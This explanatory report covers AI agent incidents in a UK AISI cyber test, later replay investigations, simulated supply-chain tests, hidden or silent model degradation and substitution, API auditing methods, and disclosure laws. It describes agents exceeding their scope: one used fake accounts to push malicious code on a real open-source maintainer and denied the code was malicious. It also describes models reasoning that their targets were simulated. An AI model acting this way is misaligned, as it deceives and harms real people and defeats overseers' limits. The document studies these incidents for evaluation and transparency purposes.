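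In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent failed with the intended methods and wrongly decided that an unrelated project on the code-sharing site GitHub was connected to the simulated network. The agent submitted malicious code to the project and used fake accounts to press the volunteer who maintained it to accept the code. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), this went on for 34 hours. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and vouched for its own work from a second account.

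The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It noted that in several cases people's vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, had prevented harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped the runs within about an hour.

AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs, an error in the instructions had made the task look impossible to solve without going beyond the agent's intended scope. But agents acted the same way in other runs where they had all the information they needed.

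AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The Hacker News cautioned against reading these counts as rates, since AISI had not established that it tested the two models under matching conditions.

The share of runs is a fairer measure. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). If the runs were independent and the models equally inclined to take such actions, a gap at least that large would appear about 2% of the time by Fisher's exact test. But the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and reused, so its choice may have influenced several others. Most of the actions also came from one agent's sustained effort.

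### "Rogue" agents and the product on sale

Headlines in August described the incidents less carefully than AISI did. The title of Moon (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*, suggests many separate attacks by both companies' models. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* ran under a headline saying that agents had gone "rogue" again.

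The word "rogue" is accurate in that nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but it could mislead readers into imagining a model that broke out of confinement or pursued its own aims. AISI had provided the internet access, and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's systems. Anthropic later concluded that Mythos 5 had stayed focused on the assigned task throughout, which is not very reassuring because ordinary customers also assign difficult tasks.

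AISI stated that the configurations it tested were not commercially available. For Sol, the tested configuration clearly differed from the public product, which has its classifiers on. The difference is smaller for Mythos 5, because invited organizations also got it without Fable 5's classifiers, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* pointed out. A partner that gave the model a hard security task and open internet access could therefore have come fairly close to AISI's setup.

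A Fable 5 customer was much further from it, since that model's classifiers interrupt nearly all sustained exploit work. But the classifiers target harmful security work, and the same persistence in finishing a task might appear in office work, which they aren't designed to flag.

### The October replays

On October 23, Anthropic and AISI each published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari called them a joint review, but AISI (2026) stated that Anthropic did its analysis independently. Findings that two separate analyses agree on are stronger evidence than findings from a joint review.

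Both relied on replays, in which the researchers put a model back into the session at a chosen point, sometimes after editing its notes, and watched what it did next. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of how often the model behaves a certain way, but only once it has already reached that point.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the company's investigation of the nine Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) gives the main replay results.

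| Starting point | Change to the session | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | None | Attacked in 83% of replays |
| Before the attack | Notes warned that real people could be harmed | Attacked in 13% |
| During the attack | None | Stopped by itself in 2% |
| During the attack | Clear evidence that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |

A warning helped a great deal before the attack but hardly at all once it was under way. Anthropic called this "momentum". After several steps, the model's own progress notes made the plan look as though someone had already approved it. According to Kumari, three other models attacked in 0% to 13% of replays from the same kind of starting point, so the situation alone did not produce the behavior.

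AISI's results were bleaker. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used simulated copies of the original test. They gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far and either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. The Indian Express article *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall when the researchers edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful but carried it out anyway.

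This appears to contradict the drop from 83% to 13% in Anthropic's replays. The difference may be due to timing, since AISI's summary described what the model had already done, and its replays may have resembled the later stage at which Anthropic's warnings also failed. The wording may matter too, since telling a model that a person is real differs from telling it that its next action could hurt someone. Settling this would require replays with the same edits at the same points.

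The model's beliefs are also hard to establish. Early in the original session, it ruled out one approach because that approach would cause real-world harm. Obsolete reports that it later reasoned that "the consequences are genuine" and carried on. At other times it decided that the maintainers were part of the simulation. In AISI's experiments, its faulty arguments always favored the conclusion that the target was simulated, which AISI took as a sign of motivated reasoning.

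A model's stated belief that its victims are simulated does little to excuse its behavior if the model can persuade itself of this. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat misbehavior as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that it is in a simulation. They found similar problems in models from several companies, most strongly in Mythos 5.

Some coverage in October merged the replays with the original event. The Indian Express said in its headline that Mythos 5 kept targeting real people despite warnings. The real maintainer was targeted in July, and the researchers' warnings came later, in simulated sessions.

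Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they more readily recognized a test. Customers would benefit from improved training but not necessarily from a model's ability to recognize tests.

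### Astra's 60 cases in 499 simulations

AISI built a new test based on what it had learned in July and ran it on Astra before the September release. Astra faced difficult security challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the response to every action, so Astra could not reach a real network or person.

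In the system card, OpenAI reports that Astra took malicious actions in 60 of 499 simulated challenges (12%). These actions included creating fake identities, making helpful contributions to win a maintainer's trust, and supply-chain attacks. A supply-chain attack targets software that the final victim relies on, as Mythos 5 did when it submitted code to someone else's project. People often summarize the result as 60 supply-chain attacks, but the card doesn't establish that all 60 cases involved one.

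That figure also applies only when the instructions did not mention whether internet use was allowed. When AISI ruled it out more explicitly, the count fell to 2 out of 500, or 0.4%. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 9% to 15% without the rule and 0.1% to 1.4% with it. One clear instruction removed most of the behavior, which is probably the test's most useful finding for a company that deploys Astra as an agent, although 0.4% would still be too high for an action that could do serious damage.

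In a subset of sessions more likely to produce the behavior, Astra considered the scope of its task every time and often went beyond it anyway, so it did not simply overlook the limits. It tried to ask the user's permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

Gooding did not mention in the headline, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, that the maintainers were simulated. A reader who remembered the July incident could easily have assumed that Astra had also targeted real people. AISI included "in simulations" in the title of its September 28 post.

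Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had good reason to think the targets were fake, the test would be much weaker evidence about real use. AISI was still investigating this at the time of the card. It later found that Mythos 5 had also described parts of its surroundings as simulated when they were real, which is a reason not to dismiss the Astra result.

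AISI found that Astra did this more often than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI had reported the opposite ranking on its decoy test, where Sol attacked in more than half the runs and Astra in none. Both results can be right. The decoy was inside the test system, while AISI's targets were on a simulated internet, and a model may have learned to respect one boundary but not the other. Neither test alone is enough to show that Astra generally behaves better or worse than Sol.

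### What a case can establish

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a behavior is possible. Since July 2026, it has been clear that a model can deceive a real person without being told to. A case can also expose a weakness that testers had not thought to measure, as the Mythos Preview incidents did for Anthropic's audit.

A case can't establish how often the same thing happens in deployment. AISI acknowledged this in August, when it said that it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions and could not tell how likely the behavior was elsewhere. The frequency in use depends on three quantities:

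rate of harm = P(situation arises) × P(model acts, given the situation) × P(nothing stops it)

Replays measure how often a model attacks once it reaches a given situation, but not how often that situation arises or how often safeguards and people stop the attack. Suppose a model attacks in 83% of cases once it reaches a situation like the one in July, and that safeguards and people stop nine attacks in ten. If the situation arises in one session in 100,000, an attack succeeds in about one session in 1.2 million. If it arises in one session in 1,000, an attack succeeds in about one session in 12,000, but the case report would be the same.

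Researchers argued over this before the 2026 incidents. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 dispute about tests of whether models secretly work against their users. An AISI report had criticized such tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Critics also objected to an Anthropic experiment in which a model threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and closed off the alternatives. Defenders replied that extreme examples show what a model can do in particular circumstances, even if they don't prove that it will do so in ordinary use. The replays address part of the criticism, because they vary one condition at a time and compare several models.

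Searching past sessions is one way to learn how often such incidents occur. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic found three in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in a set that the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity.

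Four in 481 million is not a valid incident rate, because the search covered evaluations, training environments and other internal records, and most of those sessions probably gave the model no opportunity to reach an outside system. The four cases all came from security tests in which the model had been wrongly told that it had no internet access. The search does suggest that severe incidents were rare in Anthropic's own records, as far as its automated review could detect them.

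OpenAI also replayed ordinary work. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Sol and Astra each generate a new one. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting data without approval or disabling monitoring, in 0.135% of Sol's turns and 0.063% of Astra's. Sol's rate on the decoy test was about 400 times higher. The two tests measure different behavior, but the comparison shows that a test built to provoke a model is a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary work.

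This estimate covers OpenAI's employees, whose work may differ from customers', and OpenAI warns against using it as a direct measure of safety in external deployment. Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The method also replays only the final turn of a conversation, so it could easily miss something like the July incident, which built up over 34 hours.

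Deployment settings can also change how often incidents occur. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests of office and browser work, Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase, in 18.8% of runs. With the default instructions users get, which tell the model when to ask for approval, the rate fell to 8.0%. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. A case report from a test without those instructions would exaggerate the risk to Sol's users much more than the risk to Astra's, and readers couldn't see that difference from the case alone.

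## Unannounced changes to deployed models and users' trust

A customer can select the same model name as the day before and get worse answers. The developer may have deliberately restricted some requests, or the software that serves the model may have developed a fault. Alternatively, nothing important may have changed, and the answers may have been worse by chance. These causes are hard for outsiders to distinguish. In several cases in 2025 and 2026, it took a user's logs, a public outcry or weeks of internal investigation to establish what had happened.

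### Codex requests that went to GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), dated February 5, presented a trial programme for people who do defensive security work. For everyone else, classifiers looked for suspicious activity, and the service sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in cybersecurity.

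On February 12, a subscriber who had been using the new model since the morning noticed that it had become much slower and felt different. The subscriber switched on Codex's logs, found a completed response labeled with a December version of GPT-5.2, and posted the log on the forum Hacker News under the title *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026).

The substitution was deliberate, although a bug also appears to have flagged some accounts that OpenAI had not meant to restrict. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page of developer documentation, explains the substitution and acknowledges that the classifiers may flag legitimate work. When OpenAI wrote the page, it notified users of a substitution only in a test version of its command-line tool. It promised to add the notice to its other Codex products within days. Until then, most subscribers could learn which model had answered only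 by inspecting the logs.

OpenAI expected the measure to affect a very small portion of traffic. But it applied some checks to whole accounts, so a user who triggered them could lose GPT-5.3-Codex even for harmless work and had to join the trusted access programme to get it back. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases, so that a flagged request would not affect the user's other work. One person in the Hacker News thread reported that the rerouting came back even after they had verified their identity.

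Developers using the API had clearer information in one respect. According to OpenAI documentation that a user quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, requests would return an error if the company revoked access over suspicious traffic. A developer can't mistake an error for a poor answer from the chosen model.

False alarms continued after the notices arrived. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a practitioner's blog post from April, lists complaints from people who had been reorganizing a user interface or preparing an entry for a machine-learning competition. OpenAI staff thanked one of them and said the report would help tune the classifier. Such complaints show that false alarms occurred, but not how common they were. The post also notes that companies that have to document their work need to record any switch, since their sessions may run on a different model than the one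 they configured.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

The Codex user could find the substitute model's name in a log, but the safeguard Anthropic released with Fable 5 in June 2026 would have left no such record.

The first edition of the system card, published on June 9, described new limits on requests aimed at frontier AI development. Anthropic's examples were building pretraining pipelines (the systems that run a model's first and largest stage of training), building infrastructure for training across many machines, and designing specialised chips. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less effectively. Unlike the cybersecurity and biology safeguards, these limits would "not be visible to the user".

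Anthropic named three possible methods. The service could modify the prompt before the model read it. It could apply steering vectors, sets of numbers added to a model's activations to push its behavior in a chosen direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behavior by training only a small set of weights. In each case, Fable 5 would answer under its own name.

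The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Because of this concentration, some customers would have met the safeguard often, even though it affected little traffic overall. If 0.1% of organizations accounted for all the affected traffic and each sent an average number of requests, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to about 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). If each sent ten times the average, the share would be about 3%.

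Willison (2026) reproduced the paragraph in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* and believed it was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers were protesting on social media within hours of the release. The critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company.

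Anthropic backed down on June 10, the day after the launch. It told reporters that it had made "the wrong tradeoff," apologized, and said the safeguard would now be as visible as those for cybersecurity and biology.

Anthropic removed the original paragraph when it revised the card on June 11, so readers who want the exact wording have to find an old copy or a quotation such as Willison's.

The revised card's chapter on model welfare still describes the first version of the safeguard, because Anthropic had checked whether it might distress the model. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures that resembled distress. By Anthropic's measures, the version it launched did not increase apparent distress. The prototypes also show that altering a model while it works risks causing unintended failures.

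The restriction itself remained. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, quotes a spokesperson who gave national security as one reason, for instance to keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimize their own AI chips. The company also noted that its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing AI systems, and said the safeguards did not affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work.

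### The dispute over secrecy

Anthropic argued that hiding the safeguard made it harder to evade. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," the company said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Making a safeguard robust takes time, so using a narrow, hidden one let Anthropic release the model quickly.

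An evader can use visible blocks to locate the line between allowed and forbidden requests. Suppose they can order versions of a request from clearly harmless to clearly forbidden. Each time they try the middle version and see whether the service blocks it, they can discard half of the remaining range, so ten tries narrow down the line's position by a factor of about 1,000 (2^10 = 1,024). If the service instead answers every version but makes some answers worse, the evader has to judge the quality of each answer, which is slower and less certain.

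Secrecy would probably have delayed a capable competitor rather than stopped it. Anthropic had announced the safeguard in a public document, and much of the affected work produces code whose speed or accuracy an engineer can measure. A well-equipped laboratory could have compared Fable 5's answers with those of other models. A lone researcher whose harmless project was wrongly flagged by the classifier would have had much more trouble detecting the safeguard's effect.

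Critics of the secrecy mainly argued that users must be able to tell a refusal from an honest attempt. Goldman reported that they saw this as a basic expectation of any tool. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limit "appalling" and "anti-science". *Behold Mythos!* reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade answers without telling the user. Ball also thought the practice strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behavior.

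How much reason did a user have to doubt an answer? Suppose that Fable 5 gives a poor answer to 5% of ordinary requests, and that every answer the safeguard weakens is poor. If the safeguard affects a share s of a user's requests, the chance that a particular poor answer came from the safeguard is

s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × 0.05)

At the average rate of 0.03%, the chance that the safeguard caused a given bad answer is about 0.6%, so a typical user should have blamed ordinary error. At an organization where the safeguard affected 3% of requests, the chance would be about 38%. Users could not tell which rate applied to them. A visible fallback can interrupt more people and still leave them less uncertain, because they know that an answer without a notice was not affected by this safeguard.

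Several critics objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy, so making the fallback visible did little to satisfy them. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's, which would increase the imbalance of power. Willison thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals. *Behold Mythos!* compared the restriction to Microsoft forbidding developers to build competing applications on Windows. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, suggested that the restriction would hinder AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. That seems overstated unless the classifier made mistakes, because the safeguard was aimed at the infrastructure of frontier models.

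Anthropic also deserves some credit for disclosing the hidden safeguard. Users knew about it only because the company had described it in the system card, although Goldman noted that the paragraph was buried in a 319-page document. A developer that weakened answers without disclosing it would have avoided the backlash, at least until someone detected the change.

### Detecting a substitution from outside

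The easiest check is to read the model name in the response, which is how the Codex user found GPT-5.2. This works only if the provider reports the name truthfully and a different model wrote the response. It would not have revealed Fable 5's hidden safeguard, because Fable 5 itself wrote the weakened answers.

Researchers have developed statistical tests to detect changes that providers don't report. The auditor typically has a complete copy of the model that the provider claims to offer and can send a limited number of prompts to the provider's API. The auditor then tests whether the API's answers could plausibly have come from that model.

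*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a dishonest provider who substitutes a cheaper model only some of the time. If q(x) is the probability of a substitution for prompt x, then

served answers = (1 − q(x)) × declared model + q(x) × substitute

This has the same form as the earlier formula for Fable 5's scores, but it mixes the two models' likely answers instead of their average scores.

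In a rank-based test, the auditor has the local copy generate many answers to each prompt and gives each answer a numerical score, such as the probability the model assigns to the text. The auditor also scores the API's single answer and finds its rank among the local ones. If the two models are identical, the API's answer is equally likely to take any rank, so over many prompts the ranks spread out evenly. A substitute model's answers tend to bunch at some ranks, and the test calculates whether the bunching is greater than chance would explain.

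When q(x) is small, most of the ranks come from the genuine model, which makes the few that don't hard to detect. A provider might also recognize an audit and serve the genuine model only to the auditor. The paper therefore requires prompts that look like ordinary traffic. This concern resembles evaluation awareness, except that the provider, rather than the model, recognizes the test.

Auditors also have to decide which differences count. The 2025 paper tests for any observable deviation, including one caused by quantization (storing a model's weights with less precision to save memory). But two honest providers running the same model on different hardware or software will get slightly different answers, so a sensitive test could wrongly flag both.

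*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this by allowing for a range of legitimate configurations. It first adjusts an effective temperature to remove overall shifts that honest differences in serving can cause. It then counts the answers that are still highly unusual under the reference model (the "tail") and compares that count with those from a pool of legitimate configurations, which indicate how many unusual answers an honest provider might produce.

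A made-up example shows why counting the tail helps. Suppose 1% of the advertised model's answers fall in the tail, compared with 20% of a substitute's. In 300 requests, an honest provider would produce about three tail answers. A provider that used the substitute for 10% of requests would produce about nine, a count an honest provider would reach less than 1% of the time. If it used the substitute for only 1% of requests, the expected count would be between three and four, so this audit would almost certainly miss the substitution.

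In its tests on real providers, *API-TAIL* met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints (the addresses customers send requests to). It detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests. Each audit cost cents in API charges and took a few minutes of computation on a graphics processor. The results are encouraging for customers of hosting companies, but they cover only two families of models, and detecting 1% substitution may take far more requests.

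Both methods need a local copy of the reference model, so they are best suited to open models that other companies host, such as GPT-OSS. Epoch AI found that one route to GPT-OSS ignored the effort setting. Outsiders don't have the weights of Fable 5 or GPT-5.3-Codex. For these models, an auditor can compare the service's current answers with earlier ones, if the auditor has saved enough of them.

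An auditor would need about 2,900 independent tasks before a model change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77%, at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same tasks both times would reduce the number needed, because the auditor could compare results task by task.

A narrow safeguard is even harder to find. If 0.03% of requests triggered one at random, an auditor would need to send about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. Fable 5's safeguard did not trigger at random, so an auditor who sent only everyday prompts might never have triggered it. An auditor who suspected it could have focused on questions about training infrastructure. Even a successful audit shows only that the answers changed. Finding out whether the provider intended the change usually requires its internal records.

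### Faults that lowered quality

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why many users got worse answers from Claude in August and early September of that year.

| Fault | Models | Main effect | Start and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers | Began August 5, fix deployed from September 4 |
| Wrong configuration on some servers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code | Began August 25, reversed September 2 |
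| Compiler bug in the choice of the next token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The most probable token sometimes disappeared | Began August 25, reversed from September 4 |

The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The fault affected far fewer requests on other companies' platforms, with a peak of 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and a rate below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

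About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Even a low error rate per request can affect that many people. If each request has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who makes 50 independent requests has about a 33% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.992^50). In practice, the errors were not independent, because a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Some customers were therefore affected much more than others, and their reports contradicted each other.

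The compiler bug had a longer history. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable next token because different parts of the calculation used different levels of numerical precision. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had solved the underlying problem. The workaround had been masking a second bug, which appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

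Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a task can still succeed after a corrupted step. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. It promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing of the systems that customers use. Customers could not have learned of the decline from a system card score, since the model's weights had not changed.

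Anthropic also wrote, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." None of the three faults contradicts this statement, but customers cannot verify it themselves.

A second episode, in spring 2026, resulted from both decisions and mistakes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in its coding products. The API and the models were unaffected.

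On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster. The company announced the change in a message inside the product and reversed it on April 7 after complaints.

The second change was meant to make resuming an old session cheaper. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again on every later turn, so the model no longer had a record of why it had made its choices and began to repeat itself. Human and automated reviewers missed the bug, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for Anthropic's staff to reproduce.

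On April 16, Anthropic instructed the model to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless a task needed more detail. Weeks of testing had revealed no problem, but Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, and both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower on one of them with the instruction. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after introducing it.

Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, noted that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" and that the models were not to blame. Anthropic repeated that it never intentionally degrades its models, which is consistent with the change of default if "models" means the weights. But Anthropic's decision gave subscribers who never opened the settings less computation per task, and the distinction between weights and settings would have meant little to them.

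### When the cause is unclear

Users' complaints can also suggest a bigger problem than the one that exists. In autumn 2025, users reported that Codex had been getting worse since OpenAI launched GPT-5-Codex on September 15. The company assigned a group of engineers to look for causes full time for a week. The Codex team's report, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), found no single large problem that would explain a steady decline.

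OpenAI did find several small problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. A bug in the way the software constrained the model's output sometimes made it switch languages mid-sentence, but this affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. OpenAI also suspected two extra newline characters in the text sent to the model, but these had no effect on performance.

People had also changed how they used Codex. More of their sessions relied on compaction, in which the model summarizes a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary. Tests confirmed that results got worse with more compactions in a session. Users had also connected more outside tools, and OpenAI recommended simpler set-ups based on its tests. A user in a long, complicated session could therefore get worse results even if the model had not changed.

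The remaining complaints may have a real cause, since Anthropic's tests also missed real faults at first, but a strong impression is poor evidence of a secret substitution. In the forum thread *Why Is GPT-5.4 Mini Showing Up in My Codex Usage?*, a user who had selected GPT-5.5 suspected that OpenAI was mixing in other models. As further evidence of a fault, the user had asked for the "knowledge cutoff" in the model's instructions and received a date in June 2024. But the user had the same problem with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, so the answer doesn't show which model gave it, and a model may also invent a date.

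Another subscriber, in *Three possible bugs*, reported that requests sent with the Pro setting seemed to go to GPT-5.5 mini, but said the problem might affect only one account. Without a log or a repeated comparison, readers can't tell whether such a report reflects a deliberate limit, a fault or a mistake. The February log was far stronger evidence because it recorded which model had produced a particular response.

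Both companies found that their employees and customers had been using different versions of the product. During the investigation, OpenAI moved all its internal use of Codex to the external set-up. Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build of Claude Code. Developers who test new features every day may otherwise notice faults in the public version later than customers do.

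### What is known about trust

There is little evidence on how disclosure affects trust in these services. None of the accounts of these cases includes a survey of affected users or an experiment comparing people who received a notice with people who did not. The available evidence is limited to public reaction and a few traces of users' behavior.

Fable 5's hidden safeguard drew a strong reaction. The technology blogger Robert Scoble, quoted in *Behold Mythos!*, said he had never seen the AI community so angry at a major release. Most of the people who posted had probably never encountered the safeguard, since Anthropic expected it to affect few organizations. Many were responding to the announcement itself within hours of the release. Their anger therefore suggests that a policy of secret limits can damage trust even among people whose answers never change. Because they were not a representative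 sample, their posts can't show how many ordinary customers cared, or whether the reversal satisfied those who did.

Openness after a fault may help, but it does not undo the damage. In *Anthropic*, a post about the faults of 2025, Willison welcomed the detailed explanation but observed that the company's reputation for reliable service had taken a notable hit. This is one well-informed observer's opinion, and there was no similar company that had the same faults and left them unexplained, so we cannot tell how much the explanation helped.

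In Claude Code, telling users about a lower default effort setting was not enough to make them content with it. Anthropic told users about the change when it made it, and after complaints it added notices at startup and a more prominent control. Most users still stayed on medium, the new default, and enough of them were unhappy that the company restored the old one. Some of those who stayed may have preferred the faster answers, while others may have ignored the notice or not connected it with the quality of their results.

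People may also respond to changes in quality that nobody has disclosed. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI built models to predict whether users would keep coming back, from data such as their software version, their plan and the hardware that had served them. The results gave some support to the suspicion about older hardware. This was only a correlation, and retention measures continued use rather than trust. Someone may distrust a service and keep using it because their employer pays for it.

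Visible limits can also drive customers away. According to Joseph Perla, some users wanted to rely less on Claude. They may have disliked the notices themselves or the loss of the stronger model, and a developer designing a notice would need to know which.

An experiment could separate them without secretly making anyone's work worse. Researchers could give every participant the same set of answers, some good and some poor, and vary only the accompanying information. One group would see a notice beside each answer that came from a weaker model, a second would read a general warning that the service might limit some unspecified answers, and a third would receive no information. The researchers could then measure how often people checked each answer and whether they caught the mistakes. A useful notice would make people check the weaker model's answers more carefully without making them doubt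 the rest. Researchers could not detect that difference by asking people only whether they trusted the company.

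## What developers must disclose and what they should

Users learned about Fable 5's hidden safeguard because Anthropic described it in the system card. Three laws, one from the European Union and two from US states, now require developers to tell the public some things about a new model, but leave most decisions about test scores to the developer.

### The law in December 2026

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
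|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Models covered | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 training operations | Models that took more than 10^26 operations to train | Same as California |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

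The EU's AI Act (2024) requires any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market to keep technical documentation, including test results, for the EU's AI Office. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. The public gets much less, mainly a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also test it for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

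The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a detailed way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. For each model with systemic risk, signatories send the AI Office a Model Report describing the versions on offer or in use and how their safeguards and risks differ. Their tests must match the elicitation a realistic attacker could manage and the tools users are likely to have. No other rule in the three jurisdictions comes as close to making developers state which configuration they tested. But only officials receive the full Model Report. Signatories publish a summary if the public needs one to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information, so a customer may never see the comparison between versions.

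Under the Code, signatories also generally update the Model Report for their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if something undermines their argument that the risks are acceptable. If they plan a change that would undermine that argument, they must update the report before making it. Weakening a safeguard could require such an update. Lowering the default effort, as Anthropic did in Claude Code, would not, because it makes the model less useful but no more dangerous.

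The European Commission can fine a provider for supplying misleading information, as well as for breaking the main rules. It gained that power only on August 2, 2026, so the rules have little enforcement history.

California's SB 53 puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model, and a system card can serve as that report. The report must include details such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

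Developers do not have to state which snapshot, scaffold, effort setting or safeguards they used in their tests. A company could comply with a card that contained no ordinary benchmark scores. But it must list "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses". A rule that blocks exploit writing for all ordinary customers probably counts, while a limit on flagged accounts probably doesn't. It is unclear whether secretly weakening some answers, as the first version of Fable 5 did, would count.

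A "substantially modified version" of a model needs a new transparency report, but each large developer defines "substantial" in its own safety framework. Because the phrase refers to the model, a new classifier, fallback or default setting that changes what customers get but not the model probably wouldn't require a new report.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from frontier models. Large developers also may not misrepresent how well they follow their own frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The rule doesn't cover an inflated coding score, although general consumer law might. The rule might cover an inflated claim of danger, since it doesn't distinguish between exaggerating a risk and playing it down.

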